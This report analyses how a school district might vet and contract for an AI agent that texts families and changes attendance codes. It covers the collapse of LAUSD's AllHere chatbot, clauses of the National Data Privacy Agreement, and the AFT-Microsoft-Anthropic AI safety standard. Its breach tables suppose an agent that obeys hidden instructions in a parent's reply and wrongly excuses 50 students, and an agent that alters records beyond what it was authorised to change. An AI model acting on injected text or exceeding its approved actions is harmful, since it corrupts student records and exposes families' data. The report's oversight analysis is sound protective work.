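All of these checks take staff time. In CoSN's 2026 survey, 65% of technology leaders said they lacked the staff they need for cybersecurity, 65% named the lack of a dedicated budget as a barrier to dealing with it, and 52% named insufficient staff skills. Budgets were also the top challenge to using technology in schools, as they have been in 12 of the 13 years that CoSN has asked. In districts with 6,000 to 24,999 students, the invented district's size group, IT departments most often had 11 to 20 people. Most of them presumably spend the day keeping devices and networks running.

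The survey also asked what information districts require from vendors:

| Information about the product | Districts that require it |
|---|---|
| Safety | 55% |
| Interoperability (how well it works with other systems) | 46% |
| Usability | 45% |
| Evidence behind its design | 41% |
| Accessibility for all learners | 29% |
| None of these | 31% |

The categories come from a shared framework of five quality indicators, and 54% of the leaders didn't know the framework. "Safety" in that framework mostly means privacy and security, so a district among the 55% could still have no information about what a product sends or changes. Few districts are likely to ask specifically about agents, since most of the leaders couldn't explain agentic AI.

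The interoperability check is a good time to ask what actions an agent can take, because the reviewer is already looking at how the product connects to other systems. Asking which fields the product can write to would add little work. A designated person does the check in 52% of districts, but 24% have no established process for it. One leader complained that supervisors and directors still buy technology without doing "any research".

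According to CoSN, 37% of districts plan to improve how they vet companies that receive student data and the agreements they sign with those companies. CoSN doesn't report whether any of those plans cover the actions an agent can take.

### AllHere and the Los Angeles chatbot

AllHere, the best-known failure among school AI vendors, started out working on absences. According to LA School Report, its first idea was to use data to list the students most likely to become chronically absent. Educators told the founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, that the lists weren't much help. The company then switched to automated text messages that nudged parents in the style of a friendly chatbot, similar to what the attendance agent does.

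Los Angeles then hired AllHere for a much larger project, a chatbot called "Ed" that appeared as an animated sun. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho introduced it in early 2024. Ed was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages and help improve attendance (Education Week, 2026). The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years (Education Week, 2024).

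The project lasted about three months after its launch. AllHere furloughed most of its workers, Smith-Griffin left, and the district turned the chatbot off. By then, the district had paid AllHere $3 million (Associated Press, *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search and months on paid leave*, 2026). AllHere's technology chief told the Los Angeles Times that "a very small team" had stayed on, mainly to prevent interruptions and help with the transition (*LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver*, 2024).

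Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, reported that former AllHere executive Chris Whiteley had warned district officials by email weeks before the collapse that Ed violated basic principles of student privacy. Whiteley had been the company's senior director of software engineering until he was laid off in April. He later told district investigators that Ed included students' personal information in every prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question, according to a summary in Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*.

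Those investigators worked for the district's inspector general, who had opened an inquiry by mid-July (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). The teachers' union urged the district to bring in outside lawyers. A district spokesperson said security measures barred AllHere from storing student data outside the US without permission, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. The Federation of American Scientists memo presents the data misuse as established. But the public evidence is mostly Whiteley's account, and the inspector general doesn't seem to have published any findings.

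AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). They allege Smith-Griffin obtained nearly $10 million from investors by lying about the company's revenue, and spent some of it on a house and a wedding (Law360, *USA v. Smith-Grffin*). The charges do not concern student data. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty (Inner City Press, 2024) and by April 2025 was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, but no outcome seems to be public.

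In 2026, FBI agents searched LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters. He resigned nearly four months later, in June, according to CBS News' *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation*. The Associated Press says agents also searched a property near Miami that reportedly belonged to someone who had worked with AllHere. When Carvalho resigned, authorities had not explained what they were investigating or accused him of any crime, so it is unclear how much of the investigation concerns AllHere. Carvalho's lawyers say he always acted within the law, and in 2024 he denied any personal involvement in choosing the company.

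An ordinary review could have caught several of the problems with Ed if it had gone beyond the usual documents. Audited financial statements might have shown that AllHere was running out of money, which security questionnaires and SOC 2 reports are not designed to reveal. If prosecutors are right about the revenue figures, the company's own summary of its finances would have been useless, and the district would have learned more by phoning the customers AllHere said it had.

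Those calls could also have revealed how little experience the company had with such work. Ed had to combine student information from many separate systems. In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), the analyst Michael Feldstein said there was "no evidence that they had experience as system integrators" and guessed that the job could cost ten times what AllHere was getting. A purchasing office can spot a price that low by comparing bids or asking another district what similar work cost. Experts also told Education Week that the district hadn't clearly defined the problem it wanted to solve and had set an overly ambitious timetable. A good request form would have exposed the unclear definition before anyone contacted a vendor.

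The alleged privacy problem was harder to find in documents. A subprocessor list could have named the supplier of Ed's AI model, but it wouldn't have shown which student details went into each prompt. Someone would have had to read a sample of real prompts. Otherwise, the one-page summary of data flows that Nair and Greenstadt recommend for each new feature might have led someone to ask about those details. Whiteley's emails already provided the same information, so the district also needed someone with the authority to pause the project after reading them.

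SREB's list includes questions about exit strategies and transition help if a product shuts down. These questions matter more for an agent than they did for Ed, which mainly provided answers. If the attendance agent's vendor failed, hundreds of families might be waiting for replies, and the clerks who used to make the calls might have other jobs. Before approving the agent, the privacy officer should ask for the vendor's financial accounts and find out who would take over the calls.

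## Signing the data privacy agreement

The invented district needs a signed data privacy agreement (DPA) with the attendance vendor before it can buy the agent. The privacy officer may not have to write one, because many vendors have already signed the National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), a standard DPA that other districts in the same state can usually adopt by adding a signature. However, the NDPA deals with data and has no terms on what software may do.

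### The consortium and its registry

A group of Massachusetts districts created the Student Data Privacy Consortium in 2015, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*, and the consortium released the NDPA, the first national agreement, in 2020. The consortium belongs to the Access 4 Learning (A4L) Community, a nonprofit whose members include districts, state agencies and software vendors, so both sides of the contract helped to write the NDPA.

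State alliances of school districts adapt the NDPA to their state's law. The Student Data Privacy Consortium's *AZ State Alliance Membership* lists an annual membership fee of $200 for districts with fewer than 5,000 students and higher fees for larger ones. Washington's schools pay nothing, according to *Your District Has Access to Free Privacy Tools!* (2026), a notice from WSIPC, the cooperative that runs the state's alliance.

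The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports participating districts in 40 states and more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. CPO Magazine's *Privacy Shouldn't Depend on Your ZIP Code* counts 131,000 agreements, 34 statewide alliances and 34 million students, probably from older data. In April 2026, the consortium's *SDPC Resource Registry* listed 676 participating districts and 49,752 agreements in New York. That is about 74 agreements per district, far fewer than the 2,744 apps that Lightspeed found in an average district, although some of those apps may collect no student data.

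The registry is a searchable database of these agreements. Users can see the signed contract, its start and end dates, the data it covers and its status, according to the Student Data Privacy Consortium's *Registry User Role Definitions*. A district doesn't have to list a product that collects no data, according to the consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This exemption makes sense for a calculator app, but an agent that keeps no data of its own might also go unlisted, even though it could edit hundreds of records in the district's systems.

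The consortium published the current version of the NDPA, 2.2, on November 19, 2025, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. Older versions are still common. One district's agreement from December 2025, A4L's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025), uses version 2.0, and in May 2026 the Student Data Privacy Consortium still offered version 1 templates for several states. The privacy officer should check the version before relying on any clause, because some differences between versions affect agents.

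### Adopting another district's agreement

Suppose a neighboring district has already signed the standard NDPA with the attendance vendor. The vendor must also sign Exhibit E, the General Offer of Privacy Terms, which offers the same terms to other districts. The neighbor uploads both documents to the registry. The invented district finds them, checks that they cover the right state and product, and signs Exhibit E. According to A4L's guide to using the contract, *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), the offer normally works only within one state and lasts for the term of the original agreement.

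The consortium estimates that standard agreements have saved districts and vendors over $111 million. It assumes that each agreement saves one hour of negotiation on each side, at $250 an hour, and doesn't report measuring either number. Negotiations between lawyers could easily take longer, but a small district with no lawyer might have accepted the vendor's terms without negotiating, and so saved no time. If the one-hour estimate is right, the invented district would save 274 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, on the 274 agreements assumed earlier.

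Exhibit E extends the first district's privacy terms to other districts, but it doesn't show how carefully that district reviewed the product. The district may have tested the agent for a month, or it may have signed quickly because a principal wanted the product within days. The registry would show the same contract in either case.

The neighbor's settings may not transfer either. For example, the neighbor may have switched off code changes so that a clerk enters every excuse by hand. The standard DPA has no field for settings, so it would show that choice only if the two sides had included it in the product description. The neighbor could have put the restriction in its purchase contract instead, but Exhibit E doesn't extend that contract to anyone else. The DPA may not even show which data the neighbor decided to share, because Exhibit B, the list of student data, now covers everything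 the product can collect. A district that shares less can indicate this in the registry.

The same settings could also work well in one district and badly in the other, for instance because only one keeps custody orders on paper. The Student Data Privacy Consortium states on the registry's login page that it does not guarantee that listed products suit a particular district or that the stored agreements comply with every state law. But the registry does give the privacy officer the name of a district to call, and that call may be more useful than the contract for finding out how the agent behaves.

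### School official status, products and data

*Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (Williams) contains the full text of version 2.2, which a lawyer wrote with members of the consortium. Its preamble says the services may include storing, managing and retrieving student data in the cloud, and educational software that lets the vendor access, store and use the data. "Managing" could cover editing an absence code. The preamble doesn't mention software that contacts families or decides which records to change, although the words "may include" allow for other services.

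Clause 1.1 uses FERPA's language to make the vendor a school official and puts the vendor's use and maintenance of student data under the district's "direct control and supervision". The contract doesn't specify whether this control covers the agent's decisions, but it refers to control as set out in both the DPA and the service agreement, the separate contract or terms for the product. If the service agreement limits which codes the agent may change, those limits are part of the district's control. Without such limits, the district has little in writing to show that it controls anything beyond the data.

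Exhibit A describes the vendor's products. Under clause 4.2, the vendor may use student data only to perform the services in Exhibit A or as the district instructs. A description as broad as "attendance platform" would cover almost anything the agent does. With a narrower one, such as "texts guardians about absences and suggests codes to a clerk", a vendor that let the agent change codes by itself would arguably be using student data for an unauthorized purpose.

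The district and the vendor fill in Exhibit A even in the standard version, so a precise description doesn't require a modified contract. But Exhibit A is a poor place for detailed rules, and the consortium might treat a page of conditions there as a change to the standard terms. A district that joins through Exhibit E gets the description the first district accepted.

Exhibit B lists types of data, and the vendor marks each one as required or optional for each product. For the attendance agent, the vendor would mark daily attendance, student names and ID numbers, guardians' names and contact details, and messages the service captures. It might also mark the family's language and health data, since parents often explain an absence by describing an illness. The form has no column to show whether a product only reads the data or also changes it. A dashboard that displays absence codes and an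 agent that rewrites them could have the same mark in the attendance row.

The NDPA defines student data broadly, to include information about a student that the vendor gathers, creates or infers, and metadata that still identifies someone. A parent's reply, a label such as "likely to be skipping school" and a log line naming a student would all normally count. The NDPA also treats all student data as education records. FERPA leaves open whether the agent's logs are education records, so this gives the district an answer by contract, though the contract can't bind a court or the Department of Education.

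Clause 2.2 could conflict with the agent's job. It requires the vendor to refer parents to the district if they contact the vendor to correct student data. A father who disputes an absence by text may count as contacting the vendor, even though he thinks he is texting the school. But the product is designed to change attendance codes when parents reply, and the clause doesn't distinguish excusing a real absence from correcting one recorded by mistake. The district could remove the doubt by giving written instructions for each kind of reply.

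### Subprocessors, training and deletion

Clause 2.3 requires the vendor to have an agreement with each subprocessor, such as the supplier of the agent's AI model. The agreement must protect student data at least as strictly as the NDPA and forbid its sale, but it can consist of click-through terms. A small vendor might accept a large AI company's standard terms without comparing them with the NDPA, and the district wouldn't see any difference unless it asked for the terms.

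The standard clauses don't require the vendor to name its subprocessors or report when it replaces one. State law may require this, as it does in Illinois. Otherwise, the vendor could switch AI models without telling the district, and the agent might start interpreting parents' replies differently without anyone in the district knowing why.

Version 2.2 of the NDPA doesn't mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or model training in any clause, exhibit or definition. EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, a map of the contract's clauses, also reports no mention of them. In a June 2025 newsletter, A4L (2025) reported that the NDPA team was considering AI requirements and expected the revisions to be available toward the end of the year. Version 2.2 came out that November without AI requirements.

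General clauses still limit training. Clause 4.2 restricts the vendor to performing the service, and clause 4.7 bars other commercial uses of student data unless the district or a parent authorizes them. Training a general-purpose model on identifiable messages therefore seems to violate the agreement. It is less clear whether the vendor could use those messages to improve the attendance agent, because it could argue that this is part of the service.

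The limits on de-identified data are much weaker. Clause 4.5 lets the vendor use it for "research, development, and improvement" of its products, which would probably include training, even after the agreement ends. The vendor must follow federal standards or guidance when it removes identifying details, but these are hard to remove reliably from parents' messages, which can mention events like the grandfather's funeral in Ogden.

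Some agreements, such as Wilson Language's *Colorado DPA Acadience* (2026), forbid the vendor to train AI with student data. That agreement also gives the vendor 72 hours to report a subprocessor's misuse of data after discovering it. In version 2.2 of the NDPA, the same ban would still allow training on de-identified messages, because the NDPA's definition of student data excludes them.

The agreement also has no terms on automated action. The closest is clause 4.7, which allows customized learning and bars a vendor from profiling a student for purposes other than the service. The clause would allow an attendance agent to profile a student, since the profile would be for the service. No clause requires a person to approve a message, limits which records software may change, or requires the vendor to log the software's actions.

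Clause 4.6 requires the vendor to delete student data within 60 days of a written request or of the agreement's termination, unless the district directs otherwise or the law requires the vendor to keep the data. While the agreement is active, the vendor follows its own retention schedule, if it has one, and the district can ask to see it.

Deleting data early usually protects students, but with an agent it can also destroy evidence of why the agent acted. A text and a log entry may be the only explanation for an excused absence, and the NDPA sets no minimum time for keeping them. If the vendor normally deletes both after 30 days, a clerk who questions the absence two months later will find only the absence code. Deleting the vendor's copy also doesn't reverse any changes the agent made in the district's student information system.

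### New capabilities and the 30-day window

Under clause 1.2, a vendor can add related products or services with "new or enhanced capabilities" after the district has signed. The vendor sends the district an addendum, and the addition becomes part of the DPA unless the district objects in writing within 30 days of receipt. Murray (2024), in *NDPA v2*, explains that the addendum removes the need to sign a new agreement. According to Murray (2025), in *NDPA v2.1*, version 2.1 added the objection period for product changes. Districts with version 2.0 agreements have that period for new types of data but not for new products.

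Suppose the attendance vendor develops a feature that texts students directly, and sends the addendum on June 20. The privacy officer is away for much of the summer and opens it on July 27. By then the feature is already part of the DPA. The district doesn't have to buy it or turn it on, so students may not have been affected yet. But the officer has missed the most obvious opportunity to notice that the agent would collect information from children, which could bring COPPA into the review.

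Treating a district's silence as consent to an update extends the existing privacy protections to new features. If the district had to sign every update, those features might operate for months without clear privacy terms. The rule is reasonable when the main concern is how the vendor handles data, but it works less well when a new feature lets the agent take a new kind of action.

A vendor may also be able to add an action to its agent without sending an addendum. The vendor must update Exhibit B when a material change adds new types of data, but an agent that sends messages needs much the same data as one that drafts them for a clerk. If Exhibit A describes the product broadly, the vendor could argue that the DPA already covers sending, though a narrow description would make that argument harder.

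The NDPA doesn't specify what happens after a district objects. If a district joined through Exhibit E and has concerns about data changes, A4L recommends that it contact the vendor within the 30 days and possibly negotiate a replacement agreement. Someone at the district would first have to read the addendum, and if each of the invented district's 274 agreements changed once a year, its privacy officer would receive about five a week.

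### Whether a wrong action is a data breach

The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in 2020 that the first NDPA didn't define a data breach. Version 2.2 defines one as an unauthorized release, access, disclosure or acquisition of student data. The incident must also compromise the security, confidentiality or integrity of data that the vendor maintains, and violate state or federal law. Under clause 5.4, the vendor must notify the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach, unless that would disrupt a police investigation. The district then tells the families.

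Clause 5.3 is broader than the breach definition. It requires safeguards designed to protect student data from the events in that definition and also from unauthorized modification, destruction and use. The two clauses would apply quite differently to the attendance agent's mistakes.

| What the agent does | Is it a data breach? | Is it an unauthorized modification under 5.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts a father after a court order has removed his right to see school records | Probably, because the text discloses student data | No, because no record changes |
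| Excuses an absence after a student replies from a parent's phone | Probably not, because the mistake is a change to a record | Doubtful, because the district let the agent change codes |
| Excuses 50 students because of hidden instructions in a parent's reply | Unclear; it depends on whether the sender gained "access" to the data | Probably |
| Skips every family whose record lists no preferred language | No | No |

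The text to the father is the easiest of these to call a breach. The NDPA doesn't define disclosure, but All4Ed's *Students' Right to Data Privacy* recommends a definition based on FERPA that covers communicating student information by any means. The vendor could still argue that the district authorized the text by supplying the father's number. Even if the vendor accepted that it was a breach, clause 5.4 lets the vendor ask the district to pay its costs when the district caused the breach by its own action or inaction, such as failing to update a contact list.

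A wrong absence code is harder to fit into the definition. "Integrity" refers to a harm that must result from a release, access, disclosure or acquisition, and a bad edit alone isn't one of these. The code is also in the district's own student information system, while the definition covers data "maintained by the Provider". A vendor that discovered its agent had wrongly excused 500 absences might therefore have no duty under clause 5.4 to tell anyone.

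The district has a better argument under clause 5.3 because it covers unauthorized modification and isn't limited to data on the vendor's servers. The vendor must also follow at least one recognized security framework, such as NIST's. But the clause requires safeguards, not correct results, so one wrong code wouldn't prove the vendor had broken it. It also sets no deadline for reporting a wrong change. If the district could show the safeguards were inadequate, the NDPA would let it end both the DPA and the service agreement.

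Finding the evidence could be difficult. Under clause 5.2, the vendor arranges a security audit or assessment at least once a year and after any breach. The district can request a copy, which the vendor provides with redactions and under a confidentiality agreement. This helps with the Future of Privacy Forum's earlier concern that many districts might audit one company at the same time. But the standard clauses don't give the district a right to run its own tests of the agent, and an annual security audit might not look at absence codes.

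### Four ways to add terms

A district that wants terms on training or actions can add them in four ways. Changing the standard wording gives the district more say, but it can stop other districts from adopting the agreement.

| Where the terms go | Who settles the wording | Negotiation for the district | Can other districts adopt them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supplement (Exhibit G) | The state alliance | None, but the district can't choose the terms | Yes, within the state |
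| Vendor-specific version (Exhibit H) | The vendor with the alliance, or with a district if the alliance allows it | Some, plus time for the alliance's approval | Yes, if the vendor signs Exhibit E |
| District-modified version (Exhibit H) | The vendor and one district | The most, since each side may need a lawyer | No |
| Separate service contract | The vendor and one district | Depends on the terms, but the DPA stays standard | Only the DPA |

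A state supplement takes the least work for a single district because the alliance writes it once for everyone. However, A4L's guide limits the supplement, Exhibit G, to terms that state law requires, and no state education law seems to mention agents yet. In June 2025, the NDPA team was considering clarifying that alliances could also include best practices, which would make the supplement more useful for rules about agents' actions.

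California's alliance already has an AI addendum in its Exhibit G. In CITE's *CA NDPA AI Addendum* (2024), vendors mark the types of AI their products use, such as translation, speech recognition or recommender systems. The attendance agent might need the translation mark. This mark would help a reviewer understand the technology, but it could apply both to a tool that translates a clerk's draft and to one that texts 720 families.

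A vendor-specific version could include more direct terms and still be available to other districts. All changes go in Exhibit H, so readers can see how the agreement differs from the standard one. The alliance normally has to approve the wording, which takes time but means that someone other than the vendor and a single privacy officer has read it. The vendor can refuse to sign Exhibit E for this version, and then other districts can't adopt it.

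A district-modified version lets the invented district get exactly the terms it wants, if the vendor agrees. The vendor must sign a separate agreement with each district that does this, so a company with hundreds of customers may decline to make exceptions for a district of 12,000 students. In Illinois, LTC guidance advises schools not to customize most of the state's NDPA, so that other districts can "piggy-back" on it. The concern is fair, but a district that follows this advice still lacks terms covering the agent's actions.

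The separate contract avoids changing the NDPA. Prince George's County Public Schools in Maryland uses an AI addendum for both new and existing vendors. The *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* (2025) requires vendors with AI features to describe what the system can do, which models it uses and where its training data came from. An appendix to the district's vendor documents, the *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Agreement*, requires the declaration for all digital tools. The model agreement from the National Academy for AI Instruction is another possible source of terms.

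The separate contract is probably the best choice for the invented district, which could adopt the neighbor's DPA through Exhibit E and spend its limited negotiating time on the agent's actions. Clause 1.1 already refers to the service agreement as a source of district control, and the NDPA overrides that agreement only when the two conflict over student data. Both sides would need to sign the contract containing the new terms, because the NDPA also counts a vendor's terms of use as a service agreement, and the vendor may be able to change those alone.

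If 20 districts negotiate separate contracts with the same vendor, they may pay 20 lawyers to settle nearly the same question. An alliance could reduce this duplication by collecting the terms that work in a vendor-specific agreement, but a district would have to negotiate those terms first.

### What a standard agreement is worth

The best argument for the NDPA is that many districts would have worse contracts without it. CPO Magazine's article, written by a staff member at the organization that hosts Washington's alliance, argues that privacy protections used to depend on whether a district could afford lawyers and security staff. A shared contract gives a rural district the same basic terms as a large city and lets both spend more time checking how products work. The author has an interest in the system's success, but the argument is convincing for a district with one privacy officer.

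Vendors also benefit, because one standard agreement is easier to understand than hundreds of different ones. The Future of Privacy Forum, which helped draft the first version, described small companies that lacked lawyers or bargaining power and so signed contracts they knew they couldn't follow. A small company may still sign an unsuitable standard agreement to avoid losing a sale, and the Forum warned that such companies often have little chance to negotiate terms that don't fit their business.

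The main risk for districts is treating the signature as approval of the product. According to Murray, vendors that sign the standard NDPA can get a "Standard" badge, and those that sign a vendor-specific version can get a "Modified" one. The badge shows which kind of privacy contract the company signed, and the company could earn it without anyone having tested the product. Teachers who see one on a sales page could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

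Districts could also misread a company's signature on the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary set of promises managed by the Future of Privacy Forum, as proof of how it handles data. Illuminate Education had signed the pledge before a breach exposed student data in late 2021 or early 2022. *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (THE Journal, 2022) reports that the Forum later removed the company from its list and referred the matter to federal and state authorities. It was the first such removal. An NDPA, unlike the pledge, gives a district contractual rights, but a signature on either shows only what the company promised.

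The invented district could make the difference clearer on its list of approved software. The attendance agent's entry could have two columns instead of a single check mark, one showing that the privacy agreement is signed and the other listing the actions the district has approved. The second column should stay empty until the district finishes reviewing those actions, even if the vendor has signed everything the district sent it.

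## Writing contract terms for what the agent does

If the invented district adopts its neighbor's privacy agreement, it has to put its rules for the agent's actions in the service contract. The privacy officer can borrow some of the wording from the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools, a 31-page agreement that Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction signed in September 2026. Several of its ten principles deal with agents. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), signed for the Academy.

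### What the standard requires of agents

The standard treats an AI feature as action-taking if it can initiate, approve, transmit, modify or execute actions for a user. The attendance agent qualifies. Including "approve" was a good idea because a vendor might try to satisfy an approval rule by having a second AI model accept the first one's changes. Under this definition, the second model is also an action-taking feature. A tool that drafts texts for a clerk is not action-taking, even if the clerk sends every draft without reading it.

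The strictest rule protects students. A district must be able to turn off action-taking features for student users. If students may use the product, any feature that acts for them outside the provider's own systems, with real consequences there, must be off until an authorized administrator turns it on. An assistant that emails a teacher through another company's mail system would start off, while one that sorts a student's files in the provider's own storage could start on. Features that detect bullying or self-harm may also start on, provided they don't take consequential action outside the provider's systems without human review or controls the district has approved.

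Turning a feature on requires four things:

- The district explicitly approves it.
- The feature has scoped permissions, so the attendance agent might reach absence codes but not grades.
- People oversee it to an "appropriate" degree, which the standard doesn't define.
- The audit log is complete. A technical addendum requires providers to keep logs for at least 180 days and to stop ordinary users from editing them.

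The oversight condition is the weakest of these. Another sentence in the same principle lets an AI system make decisions if it allows meaningful human review *or* prior approval. An agent that excused 40 absences overnight and gave the clerk a list in the morning could satisfy that, even if it had already texted some families. The 180-day period for keeping logs is also short for attendance. A provider could delete the log of a September 10 absence on March 9, well before a family disputes the year's total in June.

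Under a separate rule, a provider can't activate new autonomous actions in a district's environment without notifying the district and letting it manage the settings. This improves on the NDPA, under which a new product joins the agreement if the district doesn't respond within 30 days. But the rule doesn't require new staff features to be off by default, so one could run before anyone reads the notice. The provider must also complete a privacy impact assessment before adding a feature likely to raise the risk to students, and the standard lists "agentic authority" among the examples. The privacy officer should ask to see that assessment.

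The standard's breach definition covers unauthorized alteration of data as well as unauthorized access, disclosure and destruction. Unlike the NDPA's definition, it doesn't require a release or access, and it isn't limited to data the provider maintains. The 72-hour clock starts when the provider reasonably suspects a breach, while under the NDPA it starts when the breach is confirmed. If hidden instructions in a parent's text made the agent excuse 50 other students, the provider would very likely have to report it. If the agent excused one student by mistake, the change might not count as "unauthorized" unless the district had written down which changes it authorizes.

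### Where the standard stops

The standard covers generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for schools. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication, search and cloud computing, even when a school has licensed them. An agent that a clerk builds with an ordinary office assistant would probably be excluded, even though it could text the same parents as a covered product. Staff could easily miss this exclusion because much of the agreement's list of security certifications is about Microsoft 365.

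A district also has to ask for the terms, because the agreement is between Microsoft and the Academy, and a district can enforce the principles only after putting them in its own contract. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported that the principles would apply to existing contracts from November 1. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* and the signed text, however, districts can add them to new or existing agreements from that date.

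Enforcement can be slow. A provider that breaks a rule gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the Academy can't expel it merely because it is still working on the repair. A district that has adopted the terms can end its contract over a serious violation that the provider fails to fix. The Academy or the district can go to court sooner to stop serious ongoing harm. These remedies are too slow to stop an agent that is texting the wrong parents, so the contract should let the district switch the agent off without first proving a violation.

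Two of the most useful protections in the National Academy for AI Instruction's text don't cover districts. An addendum about the Academy's own use of Microsoft's products prohibits "autonomous action-taking without approval". A district would have to copy that line into its own contract to get the same protection. Microsoft also promises to defend the Academy and the union if a district or user sues them over one of the products, but it doesn't promise to defend a district if a parent sues.

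### Whether it would cover the attendance agent

As things stand, the standard wouldn't cover the attendance vendor's agent. The vendor hasn't signed it, and if the agent runs on a signatory's AI model, the signatory is supplying a general cloud service, which the standard excludes. The hypothetical district could still ask the vendor to accept the same terms, though they would apply unevenly.

| Term | Would it apply to the attendance agent? | Reason |
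|---|---|---|
| Off by default | No | Staff use the agent, and it acts for the district |
| Four conditions for turning it on | Unclear | They may apply only to features for students |
| Human review of decisions | Probably | The agent decides whom to contact and which absences to excuse, though a later review may be enough |
| Notice of new actions | Yes | The rule isn't limited to student features |
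| Notice of altered records | Partly | The alteration must be unauthorized |

It is unclear whether the four conditions cover features that staff use, because they apply to "any such capability" in a paragraph that opens with a rule about student users. A vendor could argue that the conditions are only for students. The district could reply that the paragraph's list of capabilities is general, and that the sentence just before the conditions bars all AI systems from exceeding their authorized limits. The broader reading seems slightly better to me grammatically, but nobody should have to rely on it. Adding "including features that staff use" would settle the argument.

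### Anthropic's agreement and the missing companies

The AFT (2026) and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, announced on November 10 that Anthropic had also signed. The agreement took effect the same day (Modan, 2026). The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic defines an action-taking feature, a breach and a covered product the same way Microsoft's does.

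The main reported difference is how districts get the protections. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) relays the union's statement that the standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. That would help districts that haven't requested the terms. However, the signed text keeps the process for requesting them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* also define the parties' entire understanding as the terms themselves and certain named documents, and the standard isn't among them. A district should get Anthropic to confirm in writing that the standard applies.

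It matters which document controls. Anthropic promises in its own data terms to give notice of a security breach within 48 hours, a day sooner than the standard. But an alteration counts under those terms only if a failure of Anthropic's security led to it, and an agent can misread a parent's text without any security failure.

The student default-off rule has little effect on Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic limits the product to educators aged 18 or over. But the product does include agents, Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code, according to EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers*. If a clerk used Cowork to contact families, the district would have to rely on the standard's other rules, and Anthropic could argue that the standard excludes Cowork as a general-purpose tool.

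No third company seems to have signed by early December. OpenAI is a founding partner of the Academy, and in September Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were willing to make this kind of agreement. Google, the leading supplier of technology to US schools, hasn't signed either.

### Critics and defenders

Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" that doesn't properly address AI's effects on learning and well-being. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Keierleber asked Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, about skeptical parents' concerns. Spelhaug said that companies need to build such standards until lawmakers act, and that districts can enforce this one. Clancy is right that a contract about data and controls can't show whether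 a product helps children learn, though that is a lot to expect from a privacy agreement.

Another objection concerns de-identified data. The standard bans companies from training AI models on it but lets them use de-identified technical data to improve their products. Sparks cites research in which AI models identified people in supposedly anonymous data by combining background facts and writing style. None of those studies used student data, but families' explanations for absences contain many background facts.

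The union's independence is also open to question because it is negotiating with companies that help pay for its Academy, a five-year, $23 million project with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center before Anthropic signed mocked Weingarten for working with the company instead of opposing its push into schools. However, Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City union, still supports the city's moratorium and wants trained teachers to examine the products before anyone considers lifting it. The advocacy group Fairplay applauded the union leaders, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach*.

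Weingarten told Fortune that the agreement has "real teeth", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also stressed its audit and enforcement provisions. So far, few districts can use those provisions. Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest in adding the standard to their contracts. A district that adds it gets only the remedies that its contract or the law already allows, and those may be small.

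### Who pays when nobody negotiates

A district that accepts Anthropic's standard K-12 terms, for example, is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output. Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that other companies supply through its service, which could include a connector to the student information system.

The terms limit each side's liability to $100 or the fees the district paid in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. Claude for Teachers is free, so the limit for a district that pays Anthropic nothing else would be $100. Adopting the union standard wouldn't obviously raise that limit. Anthropic will defend a customer only against outside claims that paid use of the service infringed someone's intellectual property. That promise wouldn't cover a parent's lawsuit over an agent sending a child's records to the wrong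 adult.

The district agrees to defend Anthropic against some claims, including claims about data the district supplied. Many states restrict such promises by public bodies, and Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) removes the district's promise where state law prohibits it. The addendum also requires both sides to agree in writing to any material change during an order's term, so Anthropic can't make such a change midyear just by posting new terms online.

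A low liability limit is easier to defend for a free product than for one the district buys to run its attendance system. Suppose the invented district pays the attendance vendor $2.50 per student, or $30,000 a year. A limit of one year's fees might cover the staff time needed to correct several hundred absence codes, but probably not a lawsuit over a text that revealed a child's school to an abusive parent. The district could ask for a higher limit and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of other people's claims. It should also ask for proof of insurance, because an indemnity is worth very little if the vendor has no money. AllHere went bankrupt within months of its chatbot's collapse.

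### Terms the district still needs

The most important addition to the contract is a list of actions the agent may take, with all others forbidden. The vendor then knows what to build, and "unauthorized" has a meaning in the breach and security clauses. A list of forbidden actions would always be incomplete, because the vendor can add abilities the district hasn't thought of.

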